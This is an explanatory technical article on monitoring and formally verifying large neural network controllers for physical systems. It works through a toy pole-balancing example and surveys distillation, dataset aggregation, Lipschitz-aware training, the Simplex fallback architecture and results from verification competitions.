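# Monitoring a Large Neural Network Controller with a Small Verifiable Surrogate

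## Why a large neural controller is hard to verify, and what a small copy can do

A neural network controller is software that reads measurements from a machine and outputs a command, such as a fan speed, steering angle or thrust. Training adjusts thousands or millions of numerical weights until the commands work well on recorded or simulated data, so nobody writes the control rule by hand. In *Towards Safe and Robust Neural Network Controllers at CERN*, Fink, Adiego and colleagues list attempts to use such networks to regulate cooling towers and steer particle beams. A network that does well in every test may still output a bad command for an input that no test contained, and one such input may be enough to make a machine overheat or crash.

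A mathematical proof could establish that a neural controller behaves correctly, but a network large enough to perform well is often too large for such a proof. Engineers can therefore build a surrogate, a much smaller network that imitates the large one. They prove what they can about the surrogate and run the two networks side by side. The surrogate helps check the large network's commands and can take over when a command looks wrong.

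### The basic terms

The *plant* is the physical system under control, together with its equations of motion. In a cooling tower, the plant includes the water, the fans, the surrounding air and the physics that determines how fast the water warms or cools. The *controller* turns measurements into commands, such as a water temperature into a fan speed. The plant and controller form a *closed loop* because the fan speed changes the water temperature, which then affects the next fan speed.

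Fink and colleagues use a temperature example to distinguish functional requirements from safety requirements. The functional requirement is that the temperature should settle around 30 °C, and missing it is a nuisance. The safety requirement is that the temperature must never exceed 60 °C, which defines the *safe set*, the set of states the plant must never leave.

*Formal verification* means proving mathematically that a property holds for every input in a stated range. For example, a proof about a fan controller can cover every temperature between 20 and 40 °C, while testing it at 10,000 temperatures in that range leaves gaps between the samples.

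Many proofs about closed loops use the *reachable set*, which contains every state the loop can be in after a given time, starting from a given set of states. If the water starts somewhere between 28 and 32 °C and the weather forecast is only approximate, the temperature ten minutes later might be anywhere from 29 to 38 °C. Tools can rarely compute that range exactly, so they compute an *over-approximation*, a set that certainly contains the true one and may be larger. A computed range of 25 to 45 °C is enough to prove that the temperature will be below 60 °C, but a range of 25 to 65 °C is too loose to prove it, even though the true range is the same.

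An *invariant set* is a set of states that the closed loop never leaves once it enters, just as a marble near the bottom of a bowl stays in the bowl when someone jogs the table. If an invariant set lies within the safe set, a loop that starts in it stays safe for all future time, and nobody has to check this step by step.

The *Lipschitz constant* of a network is the largest factor by which it can magnify a change in its input. If a fan controller changes the fan speed by at most 3 percentage points per degree, a half-degree thermometer error changes the speed by at most 1.5 points.

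A *ReLU* (rectified linear unit) is a neuron that adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the sum if it is positive, or zero otherwise. A *ReLU network* consists of layers of these neurons. Its output, plotted against its input, is made up of flat pieces that join without gaps.

### A plant with one number

The ideas are easier to follow on a plant small enough for pencil and paper. Its state is a single number x, which might be how far a balancing pole has tipped from upright, in some convenient unit. The plant obeys

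x' = 1.2x + u + w, with |w| ≤ 0.1,

where x is the state now, x' the state one step later (not a derivative), u the command, and w a disturbance such as a gust of wind, which nobody can predict but which never exceeds 0.1 in either direction. The safe set is |x| ≤ 2. Without a controller the pole falls: each step multiplies the tilt by 1.2, so even in still air a pole that starts at 0.5 passes 2 on the eighth step.

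The large controller commands u = -1.2x. This cancels the growth and leaves x' = w, so the pole is within 0.1 of upright after one step. But the controller has a hidden fault. When x is between 1.0 and 1.1, it commands +1.5, which pushes the pole the way it is already falling. From x = 1.05, the next state is 1.26 + 1.5 = 2.76, give or take 0.1. From anywhere in the faulty band, the next state is between 2.6 and 2.92, which is outside the safe set.

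The surrogate commands u = -0.7x, which gives x' = 0.5x + w. It halves the tilt at each step, so it needs several steps to do what the large controller does in one. It lacks the large controller's fault but is otherwise the worse controller.

Random testing would probably find this fault, but it becomes much less effective as the number of state variables grows. The band covers 0.1 of the 4.0 units in the safe set, or 2.5 percent, so a hundred random starting states would all miss it with a probability of about 8 percent. With three state variables, a fault that covers the same 2.5 percent of each fills only one part in 64,000 of the safe set. Long trial runs do not help, because after one healthy step the state stays within 0.1 of zero and never comes near 1.0 again unless something outside the model moves it there. Ten years of clean operating logs would therefore add little to the evidence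 from the first ten minutes.

These linear rules are fair stand-ins for networks, since a ReLU network with two neurons can compute each fault-free rule exactly. The large controller is u = -1.2·ReLU(x) + 1.2·ReLU(-x), and the surrogate uses 0.7 in place of 1.2. The fault would take a few more neurons. Because a ReLU network's output is continuous, the network would need steep ramps at the edges of the band. A ramp that climbs from -1.2 to +1.5 over a width of 0.001 has a slope of 2,700, compared with 1.2 elsewhere. A tight estimate of the Lipschitz constant would therefore reveal the fault, but computing one for a large network is also hard.

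### Why size hurts

An exact analysis of a ReLU neuron has to consider two cases: the neuron either passes its sum on or outputs zero. The neuron is linear and easy to analyze within each case, but a network of n neurons can have up to 2ⁿ combinations of cases. The ACAS Xu networks, which issue turn advisories to aircraft to avoid collisions, are a long-standing test problem. Each has 300 neurons, which gives up to 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, combinations.

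No tool checks all of these combinations. Many cannot occur, and many neurons stay on or stay off over a small range of inputs. Current tools therefore compute bounds on each neuron first and split into cases only where the bounds are inconclusive. This greatly reduces the work in practice but does not change the worst case. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026), which covers controllers that learn by trial and reward, reports that the computation exact methods need in the worst case is exponential in the size of the network.

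Widening a network can roughly double the number of questions a verifier fails to answer, or leave it almost unchanged. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), a report on the yearly competition for network verifiers, describes a new benchmark that compares image classifiers in normal and widened versions. Kaulen tested a leading tool, α,β-CROWN, on 10,000 questions about each version, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per question. The widened network raised the number of unanswered questions from 658 to 1,433 in one setting and from 236 to 401 in another, but in a third the number went from 134 to 132. Another benchmark in the competition, Relusplitter, suggests a reason. It rewrites a network into an equivalent one in which fewer neurons stay on or stay off across all the inputs being checked, and the same property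 becomes harder to prove. The remaining neurons, whose state is undecided, slow verification, and a larger network usually, but not always, has more of them.

A second difficulty is that overestimates can grow with each step of a closed loop, as the pole example shows. If the large controller has no fault and x starts within ±0.1, the true state stays within ±0.1. A crude calculation uses only the range of each term. The term 1.2x lies within ±0.12, the command u within ±0.12 and the wind within ±0.1, so the next state lies within ±0.34. This bound is valid but far too wide, because the calculation ignores the fact that u always opposes x. Repeating the calculation from ±0.34 gives ±0.92 at the second step and ±2.30 at the third. The third range extends outside the safe set, so the proof fails even though the true state never leaves ±0.1.

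The same crude arithmetic also fails on the surrogate, only one step later. The surrogate's small size helps only by making a better method practical, one that carries the relation between x and u from step to step. The serious tools all do something like this and lose much less precision at each step, but they usually lose some, and each step starts from the enlarged set left by the previous one. Marzari and colleagues observe that the bounds of a representative method for neural feedback loops grow more conservative as the time horizon lengthens. A tool can regain precision by splitting the starting set into small pieces and analyzing each one separately, but the number of pieces multiplies with every state variable it splits.

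### What the tools handle today

Verifying a network alone means checking whether every input in a given range produces an output in a given range, while verifying a closed loop means checking whole sequences of states. Fink and colleagues point out that VNN-COMP covers the first kind of problem and a separate annual competition, ARCH-COMP, covers the second, and that methods for the first generally do not carry over to the second. The figures from the two competitions differ so much that anyone who substitutes one for the other will badly misjudge what can be proved.

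In the 2026 competition for verifying neural networks on their own, the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the main track, or 94 percent, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The largest network, an image classifier called VGGNet16, has 138 million parameters, but only 18 of the questions concern it, and some of those involve changing a single pixel. Many of the other questions are similarly local. For example, one benchmark tests whether changing a given image's pixel values by 1/255 can alter its label. These results therefore do not show that anyone can prove a controller with 138 million parameters safe.

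The benchmarks that build a plant into the network are a better guide for control, and they are tiny by comparison. One of them, cersyve, asks whether a safety certificate holds over an entire bounded state space. Its networks have between 1,000 and 4,000 parameters and its plants two to six state variables. Another concerns the stability of a small flying vehicle and uses a network of 275 parameters. (For scale, the 300 neurons of an ACAS Xu network come with about 13,000 parameters.)

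The tools also make mistakes, so a computed proof can be wrong. Ladner and colleagues counted at least one incorrect result or missing counterexample for eight of the thirteen tools. The winning tool had one, while the worst had 955, partly because of a late programming error.

Closed-loop verification deals with much smaller networks. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes four tools and 12 benchmarks, in which no controller has more than a thousand neurons or five hidden layers. The plants include an inverted pendulum, a car that follows another car, and a quadrotor, and most of the proofs cover a few seconds of motion. The organisers reused the 12 benchmarks from 2025, and the list of solved problems hardly changed. The table gives results for three of the tools on three of the plants. The fourth tool, immrax, assumes that the network acts continuously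 rather than at fixed instants, so its times are not comparable.

| Plant and controller | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot avoiding an obstacle, 2 layers of 64 neurons, standard training | proved, 412 s | proved, 135 s | not proved |
| The same robot and network size, robust training | proved, 2.3 s | proved, 22 s | proved, 7.6 s |
| Quadrotor, 3 layers of 64 neurons | proved, 33 s | proved, 3,466 s | not proved |
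| Spacecraft docking, 2 layers of 256 neurons | not proved | no result listed | not proved |

The two robot controllers have the same size and control the same plant. One was trained with ordinary reinforcement learning, and the other was trained on whole sets of states instead of single points. CORA needed less than a hundredth as much time to verify the second as the first. Neuron counts alone therefore do not predict how hard a proof will be, which is encouraging for anyone who can choose how to train a surrogate.

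On the quadrotor, CROWN-Reach succeeded after splitting the starting region into 1,024 pieces. JuliaReach could complete the proof only for a starting region a hundred times narrower in each of six variables. Its proof is valid but supports a much weaker claim, and a reader who sees only the word "verified" would miss the difference.

The docking problem has stayed unsolved for another year, although its simulated runs look stable. Sasaki and colleagues attribute this to the safety requirement, a speed limit that depends nonlinearly on distance, which may be part of the cause. Growing over-approximation seems at least as likely a cause, because they also report that CORA's reachable set "explodes over time", and a reachable set does not depend on the safety requirement. The problem of balancing a pole on a cart also suggests this. Its controller issues a command every 0.02 seconds, or 500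 over the problem's 10 seconds, and CORA managed a proof only after shrinking the starting region to 40 percent in each direction. The organisers suspect that the high frequency of control steps causes the difficulty there.

Based on these results, an engineer can plan on a surrogate with tens to hundreds of neurons. The plant, the time span and the starting region will affect whether a proof succeeds as much as the network does.

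### The Simplex architecture

A controller that nobody can verify may still be usable if another component can overrule it. The best-known arrangement of this kind is the *Simplex architecture*, which goes back to the computer scientist Lui Sha. Crenshaw (2008), in a doctoral dissertation that Sha supervised, traces the idea to Sha's 2001 paper "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity", which describes a system that switches between a high-assurance and a high-performance control subsystem. Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995) had already addressed the underlying problem in *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*, which deals with industrial software that has to remain dependable while people change it. Before neural networks were involved, engineers wanted to try out new, complicated controllers on safety-critical systems and to update control software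 while the system was running.

For example, suppose we have a fast, intricate sorting program that may contain errors and a slow, simple one that has been proven correct. We run the fast program and check its output, which is easy. If the check fails, we discard the output and sort the original list with the slow program, so the final answer is always right, however bad the fast program is.

Unlike a wrongly sorted list, which does no harm until somebody uses it, a bad command moves the plant immediately and irreversibly. The check must therefore happen before the command takes effect, and it must reject bad commands early enough that the simple controller can still return the plant to safety from the state it has reached.

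*The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025) describes an architecture with three parts. A high-performance controller normally issues the commands, without any guarantee. A safe controller, generally called the *fallback controller*, is kept in reserve and is usually a simple stopping procedure or a classical controller. A *monitor* decides at run time which of the two is in charge. Engineers must design a new switching rule for each plant.

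Nesti and colleagues built two such systems, one for an inverted pendulum on a rotating arm and one for a small rover with a camera and a laser scanner. In both, the neural network ran in one isolated part of a single chip and the safety-critical functions ran in another. They report that switching to the safe controller prevented failures that the neural network would have caused. This is good evidence for switching but not for surrogates, because they treated their networks as untrustworthy from the start, did not try to verify them, and did not derive the safe controller from them.

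### Three jobs for a surrogate

Engineers can analyze the surrogate in place of the large controller, since it is small enough for the tools described earlier. The resulting proof holds only for the surrogate. To extend it to the large controller, they also need a limit on the *discrepancy*, the difference between the two controllers' commands in the same situation. They can then treat the large controller as the surrogate plus an extra disturbance, and allow for that disturbance in the proof as they do for wind. Without this limit, a correct proof for the surrogate u = -0.7x does not rule out the large controller throwing the pole over at x = 1.05.

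A monitor can also use the surrogate as a reference by comparing the two networks' commands at every step. At x = 1.05, the large controller commands +1.5 and the surrogate commands -0.735. These commands differ by more than 2.2 and act in opposite directions, which is a good reason to reject the large controller's command. But a command can differ from the reference without being unsafe. At x = 1.8, the large controller commands -2.16 and the surrogate commands -1.26, and the large controller's command is better because it brings the pole upright at once. A monitor that rejected it would raise a *false alarm*. A monitor lenient enough to avoid all false alarms may accept an unsafe command, which is a *missed alarm*. The reference's usefulness depends on how well the surrogate imitates the large controller's healthy behaviour.

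As the fallback controller, the surrogate has to act on its own, so its resemblance to the large network no longer matters. It must be proven to keep the plant safe when starting from any state in which it might have to take over. A separately designed controller could do this job just as well, as one did for the pendulum and the rover, and will do it better in some plants.

No published system appears to give one small network all three jobs. Researchers have mostly studied imitation, closed-loop proofs and switching separately, so success in one is little evidence of how a combined system would behave.

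The surrogate's jobs also make conflicting demands. A surrogate normally learns from the large controller's outputs, a procedure called distillation, and the more closely it imitates them, the more of the controller's faults it may copy. If the pole surrogate had also learned the faulty band, it would match the large controller where the monitor should flag a fault, and it would push the pole over after taking control. Verification guards against this, because a surrogate that commands +1.5 at x = 1.05 cannot be proved safe over a region that includes that state. The counterexample from the failed proof would also give the engineers a state at which to test the large controller.

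## Training the surrogate

In distillation, engineers pick a state, compute the command that the large controller would issue there, and adjust the surrogate's weights until its command comes close. They repeat this for thousands or millions of states. Because the large controller returns a command for any state they enter, they can generate as much training data as they like. The difficult decisions are which states to enter and whether every command is worth copying.

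### Copying faults or correcting them

A faithful surrogate of the large pole controller commands -1.2x in most states and +1.5 when x is between 1.0 and 1.1. A corrected surrogate commands -1.2x there too. The choice of which to train depends on what the surrogate is for.

Engineers need the faithful surrogate if they want to analyze it in place of the large controller. The corrected surrogate differs from the large controller by up to 2.82 inside the band. If engineers allow for a disturbance of that size in every state, the proof fails even for an upright pole, and they can't tell from the failure where the problem is. The proof also fails with the faithful surrogate, as it should, but it fails at states such as x = 1.05, which engineers can then test on the large controller.

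The fallback controller and the monitor's reference must both be the corrected version, and the reference must also stay close to the large controller outside the band. A single network can therefore do all three jobs only if the large controller has no faults in the region that matters. Otherwise, the cleanest solution is probably to train two surrogates on the same states, one with the original commands and one with corrected commands.

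A bad command must be detected before it can be corrected, and the obvious test is to compute the next state. For the pole, 1.2x + u has to stay within ±1.9 to leave room for the wind, and the faulty command at x = 1.05 fails this test. The smallest change that passes is to command +0.64, but this leaves the pole at 1.9, where a gust can carry it to the edge of the safe set. A trusted controller, even a slow one, would supply a better command to train on.

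This one-step test can also accept a command that comes too late. Suppose the motor can push no harder than 0.3 and the air is still. A pole at 1.8 is inside the safe set, and full effort moves it to 1.86, which passes the test. But full effort on the next two steps moves it to 1.93 and then to 2.02, outside the safe set, so no command at 1.8 could have kept the pole safe. The controller should have acted before x reached 1.5, because beyond that point a push of 0.3 is too weak to offset the growth in x at each step.

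Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026), in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, give the example of a car that is already going too fast to stop before an obstacle. Their repair procedure, ReachECO, computes reachable sets step by step until one fails the safety check, then tries other commands at that step. If none leads to a safe continuation, it goes back one step and tries again. It then changes the controller only in the regions where the search found a better command. Kresse and colleagues used it to repair controllers for three simulated tasks, including adaptive cruise control. ReachECO works on controllers that divide the state space into finitely many cells and issue one fixed command in each, so its patches do not transfer directly to a ReLU surrogate. The repaired commands could still serve as training data.

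*An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes the closest published method to a corrected surrogate. Its tool searches for a program that resembles a neural controller and satisfies a safety requirement. Each counterexample to the requirement triggers another round of the search. At run time, the program overrides the neural controller's command only if that command could take the plant out of the program's invariant set. The method therefore combines copying, correction, proof and takeover. However, a person has to write the general form of the program in advance, and success with such a program does not show that the same loop would work for a small network.

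### Inputs and architecture

Even if a large controller steers from camera images, its surrogate should normally work from physical quantities such as position, speed and heading, because a closed-loop proof has to cover every input that the plant can produce. For a car, these inputs can easily be written as ranges, which might be all positions in a lane and all speeds up to a limit, but nobody can define the set of all images that a camera might deliver from those positions in any weather.

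A surrogate with fewer inputs than the large controller loses information. If the controller steers differently in sun and in rain at the same position, a surrogate whose only input is position cannot match both commands, and ordinary training brings its output close to their average. *Bridging Dimensions* (2023) addresses this by fitting several surrogates to one image-based controller. The surrogate also needs sensors to measure its inputs at run time, and sensor errors add to the discrepancy between the surrogate and the controller.

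The verification tool restricts the surrogate's architecture, so it makes sense to choose the tool first. Fan, Huang and colleagues used three tools in *Towards Verification-Aware Knowledge Distillation for Neural-Network Controlled Systems* (2019). Sherlock handled only ReLU networks, Verisig handled only networks with smooth activation functions, such as tanh, and ReachNN accepted both. Their controllers end in a tanh neuron, whose output is always between -1 and 1, so no input can produce a steering command beyond the car's limits. A surrogate can get the same guarantee by ending in a tanh neuron too.

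### Choosing the training states

The most convenient training states are the ones the large controller visits, because its logs already contain them. For the pole, these logs contain almost no states outside ±0.1, so a surrogate trained on them could imitate the large controller perfectly near upright and still output an arbitrary command at x = 1.5.

Drift also causes trouble in less extreme cases. A small error by the surrogate takes the plant to a state slightly outside the data, where the next error is likely to be larger and take the plant further out. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) show in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* that if a copy errs with probability ε in the states that the original visits, it can make as many as T²ε mistakes over T steps. For ε = 0.001 and T = 500, that is up to 250 mistakes per run, compared with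 the 0.5 expected from the training statistics.

Their remedy is *dataset aggregation*, or DAgger, which collects data from the copy's own runs. For a surrogate it works like this:

1. Run the large controller, record each state and command, and train a first surrogate on these pairs.
2. Let the surrogate control the plant, normally in simulation, and record the states it reaches.
3. Compute the large controller's command for each of those states, without carrying it out.
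4. Add the new pairs to the old ones and train the next surrogate on the whole collection.
5. Repeat from step 2, and keep the surrogate that does best in validation.

In early rounds, the large controller may issue some of the commands in step 2. This keeps a poor first surrogate from filling the collection with states that a better one would never reach.

Under the conditions of their theorem, the extra cost of using the surrogate is then at most uTε plus a constant. Each step costs at most 1, and u is the most that one wrong command can add to the total cost if the large controller takes over afterwards. If the large controller recovers quickly from wrong commands, u is small and the bound falls from 250 to about 1 or 2, plus the constant. If a single wrong command can make the plant unrecoverable, u may be as large as T, and the bound is no better than before. These are the plants for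 which people most want a verified surrogate.

The ε in the new bound is the error of the best available network on all the collected data, so a network that is too small stays inaccurate after any number of training rounds. *Dynamic Regret Convergence Analysis and an Adaptive Regularization Algorithm* (2018) also cites a proof by Cheng and Boots that DAgger may fail to converge to a policy with low loss. *ASkDAgger* (2025) mentions two drawbacks, that DAgger needs a teacher throughout training and that it lets a half-trained copy act. Both matter less here because the teacher is software and the surrogate can practise in simulation, provided the simulation resembles the plant.

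Dataset aggregation can also uncover faults. From x = 1.95, the large pole controller brings the pole within 0.1 of upright in one step and skips the faulty band. The slower surrogate, u = -0.7x, brings it to between 0.875 and 1.075, a range that overlaps the band, and step 3 then returns the command +1.5. Engineers will catch the error if they check new commands against the plant's equations; otherwise they will train it into the next surrogate.

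Some dangerous states appear in neither controller's runs, so engineers also have to sample deliberately, for example near the boundary of the safe set or at the limits of a sensor. Fan and colleagues drew 100,000 states from the whole state space in each round of training. Even that many can miss a small region, since only one or two of them would fall in a fault region that fills one part in 64,000 of the space. In *MAGNets*, Dey, Gangopadhyay and colleagues (2024) use an easier source, the states that the large controller visited while it was still learning. These presumably include many that the finished controller avoids. Deliberate sampling may also lead a small network to use some of its few neurons to fit states that the plant never enters.

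Engineers detect drift by comparing the surrogate's imitation error on states from the large controller's runs with its error on states from its own runs. If the error is much larger on the surrogate's own runs, or grows as a run goes on, the training data lacks states that the surrogate reaches.

### Training for an easier proof

A surrogate that imitates well can still be hard to verify, and Fan and colleagues tackle this by lowering its Lipschitz constant L during training. The reason is easiest to see in ReachNN. This tool replaces the network with a polynomial and compares the two at the points of a grid. It bounds the error of the replacement by

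L·d + e,

where d is the diagonal of one grid cell and e is the largest difference at any grid point. The term L·d allows for how far the network's output can move between points. A network with ten times the L needs a grid ten times finer in every direction to keep the same allowance, which for three state variables means a thousand times as many points.

Training uses two losses. The imitation loss is the average squared difference between the surrogate's command and the large controller's command over the sampled states. The Lipschitz loss is (L - L_target)², where L is the surrogate's Lipschitz constant and L_target is a value the engineers choose. Computing L exactly takes a lot of computation, so they use an upper bound, which is the product of the largest factors by which each layer can magnify a change. This bound may be well above the true value.

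*ReachNN* (2019), the earlier paper on the tool, describes retraining with a penalty on L added to the imitation loss. Fan and colleagues argue that the right coefficient for such a penalty is hard to find. Instead, they use a separate gradient for each loss to find the direction in which changing the network's weights reduces that loss fastest, then combine the two directions according to the angle between them.

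- If the Lipschitz loss falls fastest in the direction (0.6, 0.8), the two directions agree, because the angle between them is less than 90 degrees. The step follows the line that halves the angle. Here it is (0.8, 0.4), and it reduces both losses.
- If the Lipschitz loss falls fastest in the direction (-0.6, 0.8), the directions conflict. The method removes the part of (1, 0) that would increase the Lipschitz loss, which leaves (0.64, 0.48). A small step this way improves the imitation and leaves L almost unchanged.
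- If the directions conflict but the imitation error is already within a set tolerance, the priorities swap. The step becomes (0, 0.8), which lowers L and leaves the imitation almost unchanged.

The method randomly varies the tolerance around its set value to keep training from getting stuck. Training ends when either gradient vanishes or the two point in exactly opposite directions, because any further step would then worsen at least one of the losses. It also ends when the imitation error is within tolerance and L stops falling.

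The test case was a simulated car that has to steer around an obstacle and reach a target region in 40 steps. The original network, with two hidden layers of 20 neurons, had an L of 244.3. ReachNN ran for 13 hours on this network, and its over-approximation intersected the obstacle at step 15. After retraining reduced L to 100.0, the analysis reached step 34 in just under four hours. With L at 13.1, ReachNN verified all 40 steps in 78 minutes. All three networks appeared to drive safely in simulation, although the one with the smallest L turned more slowly and passed closer to the obstacle.

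The other tools benefited less. Verisig followed a similar set of tanh networks for 6 steps at a Lipschitz constant (L) of 348.6 and for 18 steps at an L of 17.1, but it never completed a proof. In a separate test on a different plant, Sherlock took 6 seconds whether L was 8.3 or 93.6. The benefit of a low Lipschitz constant therefore depends on the tool. Fan and colleagues gave the new network as many layers and neurons as the old one, so they showed that training alone can make a network easier to verify, but not that a small network can imitate a large one.

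More recent work makes the proof part of training. *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis* (2026) trains a controller together with a contraction metric, which certifies that nearby closed-loop trajectories converge toward each other. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026), a tutorial on the α,β-CROWN verifier, presents several ways to train networks with certificates that the verifier can check. Adding an imitation loss to either approach would be a natural next step in training a surrogate.

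### Making the network smaller

*Refactoring Neural Networks for Verification* (Shriver, Xu and colleagues, 2019) presents R4V, a tool that automates the reduction in size. The engineer lists changes to the large network, such as dropping or shrinking layers. R4V works out a smaller architecture in which the remaining layers fit together, then trains it by distillation until the error falls below a threshold or time runs out. It can also remove network features that a given verifier does not support.

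The main example is DAVE-2, a network of 82,669 neurons that computes a car's steering angle from a camera image. The researchers wrote ten requirements for it. Each is that small changes to the pixels of a particular test image must keep the steering angle within 10 degrees of the correct value. They searched for a version of the network that had a mean squared error below 0.01 relative to the original and for which the verifier Neurify could settle every requirement within three hours.

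| Neurons | Mean squared error relative to the original | Requirements proved |
|---|---|---|
| 82,669 (original) | 0 | none, over 3 hours each |
| 81,405 | 0.003 | 10 of 10, just under 3 hours each |
| 77,933 | 0.005 | 6 of 10 |
| 56,621 | 0.008 | 10 of 10, under 3 hours each |
| 11 | 0.062 | 10 of 10, in seconds |

One version had 81,405 neurons after the search removed two fully connected layers, and another had 77,933 after it removed two convolutional layers. The larger version was easier to verify, so the kind of layer mattered more than the number of neurons.

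The last row calls for caution because Shriver and colleagues report the same error, 0.062, for the network of 11 neurons, one of 161 neurons and a larger one that keeps all of the original's fully connected layers. The most likely explanation is that all three ignore the image and return something close to the average steering angle. Such a network easily satisfies a requirement that small changes to the image have little effect on the steering. Engineers can detect this problem by comparing the surrogate's error with the error from always giving the same steering command.

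R4V's results were weaker on DroNet, a drone controller with more than 475,000 neurons. The verifier Planet settled only three requirements, even after R4V reduced the input from 200 by 200 pixels to 10 by 10. The DAVE-2 versions that imitate well are still far beyond what closed-loop tools can handle, and the proofs concern individual images rather than the motion of a car.

MAGNets produces much smaller networks by splitting the large controller. Dey and colleagues use reinforcement learning to train a large controller with a narrow extra layer just before the output. They then train a separate tiny network, with 4 to 16 neurons, to imitate each neuron of that layer. Linear formulas, with weights from the large controller, combine the tiny networks' outputs into a command. Over 16 simulated tasks, the tiny networks together had on average 11 percent as many parameters as the large controller.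 The table compares the average reward of MAGNets on six of the tasks with that of one tiny network trained by DAgger (higher is better).

| Task | Large controller | MAGNets | One tiny network, DAgger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart and pole | 500 | 500 | 97 |
| Inverted pendulum | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Two-legged walker (BipedalWalker) | 294 | 281 | -14 |
| Running robot (HalfCheetah) | 4,807 | 4,570 | -92 |
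| Two-link swing-up (Acrobot) | -61.6 | -76.8 | -70 |
| Car on a hill, continuous commands | 93.3 | 89.2 | 0 |

MAGNets kept most of the reward in most tasks, but the table does not show that splitting beats DAgger, because the DAgger network is only as large as one member of the group. In the walker task, for example, it has 16 neurons while the group has 64 in total. The comparison is fair in the last two tasks, where the group is a single network, and each method wins one of them. The poor DAgger scores mostly confirm that more data cannot make up for too few neurons.

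For verification, Dey and colleagues divided the state space into boxes and used Sherlock to compute the possible outputs of each tiny network in each box. A discrete version of the car-on-a-hill task needed 252 boxes. A few boxes allowed more than one action, and splitting them further can resolve the ambiguity. This analysis shows which commands the controller can issue in each box, but the main text contains no proof about the closed loop. Combining separately computed ranges can also make the result too wide, as in the crude calculation for the pole.

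Fan et al., Shriver et al. and Dey et al. all intended the new network to replace the old one. None kept the large controller running alongside the new network.

### When a good average hides a bad error

Suppose a surrogate commands -1.2x everywhere and the large pole controller has its usual fault. Their commands differ by only 0.07 on average across the safe set, but by up to 2.82 inside the faulty band. If there are three state variables and the fault fills 1/64,000 of the space, the average difference drops to about 0.00004. In this example the surrogate is right and the large controller is wrong, but the average would be just as small if the surrogate had the fault instead.

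A maximum error far above the average is a warning sign, so engineers should record the largest errors and the states where they occur. Sampling may still miss the worst state, and only a proved bound on the discrepancy between the surrogate and the controller is certain to cover it.

*Approximate Bisimulation Relation Restoration for Neural Networks Based On Knowledge Distillation* (Chen, Mo and colleagues, 2024), from Weiming Xiang's research group, uses such a bound to guide training. The method first computes the largest possible difference between a large network and its compressed copy over a range of inputs. It then finds inputs where the difference exceeds a threshold, shifts the copy's outputs there by a fraction of the maximum difference, and adds these corrected examples to the training data. It repeats the distillation and recomputes the maximum difference until that is small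 enough. In the paper's experiment, the large network had three hidden layers of 20 neurons and the copy had two layers of 5. The proved maximum difference fell by 36 percent, from 0.107 to 0.069. The experiment does little more than demonstrate the procedure, because it used only one pair of networks, with a randomly generated original, two inputs and no plant.

Standard distillation can even increase the largest difference between a network and its copy. In *Discrepancy-Based Knowledge Distillation for Image Classification Restoration*, Mo, Yang and Xiang (2024) started with three image classifiers and copies that store their weights less precisely. Standard distillation reduced the largest difference from 26.6 to 8.1 in one case, but raised it from 11.4 to 13.9 in another and from 17.0 to 1,092 in the third. When they included the computed difference in the loss, it fell to between 1.4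 and 3.9 in all three cases. Plain retraining aimed at the difference reduced it further in two of them.

The jump to 1,092 comes from a loss that rewards ever higher scores for the correct label, unlike the squared error used to train a controller. The computed differences cover only changes to one pixel of one image. The experiment is still a good reason to recompute the discrepancy bound after every round of training instead of assuming that it has improved along with the average.

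### Copied faults

A surrogate that has copied a fault from the large controller will pass any check that only compares the two, so engineers have to look for copied faults in the plant's behavior. They can simulate the plant under the training commands and look for states from which it leaves the safe set. If a closed-loop proof fails with a real counterexample, they can also run the large controller from the same state. If the plant leaves the safe set again, the surrogate has probably copied a fault. If the plant stays safe, the surrogate has made a mistake of its own and needs more training data around that state.

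A low Lipschitz constant gives some protection against narrow faults but none against broad ones. With an L of 10, the surrogate's output needs at least 0.27 units of x to rise from -1.2 to +1.5 at the edge of the faulty band, which is only 0.1 wide. The surrogate can therefore learn at most a smoothed version of this fault, which may or may not be safe. With a broad fault, such as the large controller pushing the wrong way whenever x exceeds 1.0, any accurate surrogate would do the same, even after it took over.

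## Proving that the surrogate is safe in closed loop

Once engineers have trained the surrogate, they can analyze its closed loop with the plant for all starting states at once. For the pole, where the surrogate gives x' = 0.5x + w with gusts w of at most 0.1, the calculation is short. A pole that starts anywhere in |x| ≤ 2 is within 0.5 × 2 + 0.1 = 1.1 of upright after one step, within 0.65 after two and within 0.425 after three. The bound keeps shrinking towards 0.2 but goes no lower, because a pole at 0.2 stays there under the worst gust.

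The sequence 1.1, 0.65, 0.425 is a reachability proof that covers three steps. The first figure alone also proves that a pole that starts in |x| ≤ 2 never leaves it. Every state in that set moves to a state in |x| ≤ 1.1, which lies inside the set, so the set is invariant. For plants with several state variables and nonlinear equations, the two proofs require different software.

### Stating the property

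A closed-loop property must specify the starting states, the safe set, the possible disturbances, the longest time between two commands and the length of time it covers. For the pole, the property is that if |x| ≤ 2 at the start and every gust is at most 0.1, then |x| ≤ 2 at every later step.

The set of starting states must exclude any from which no controller could keep the plant safe. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (Prebet, Teuber and Platzer, 2025) proves that a car never hits the one ahead of it, provided it starts far enough back for braking to prevent a crash.

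A proof covers every sequence of gusts, including those a simulation is unlikely to sample. In *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024) trained a network to steer a simulated Zeppelin around obstacles in turbulent wind. The Zeppelin flew 30,000 steps without a crash, but when they verified the network, they found potentially unsafe commands in large parts of its input space. The simulator drew the turbulence at random, and the dangerous sequences almost never came up.

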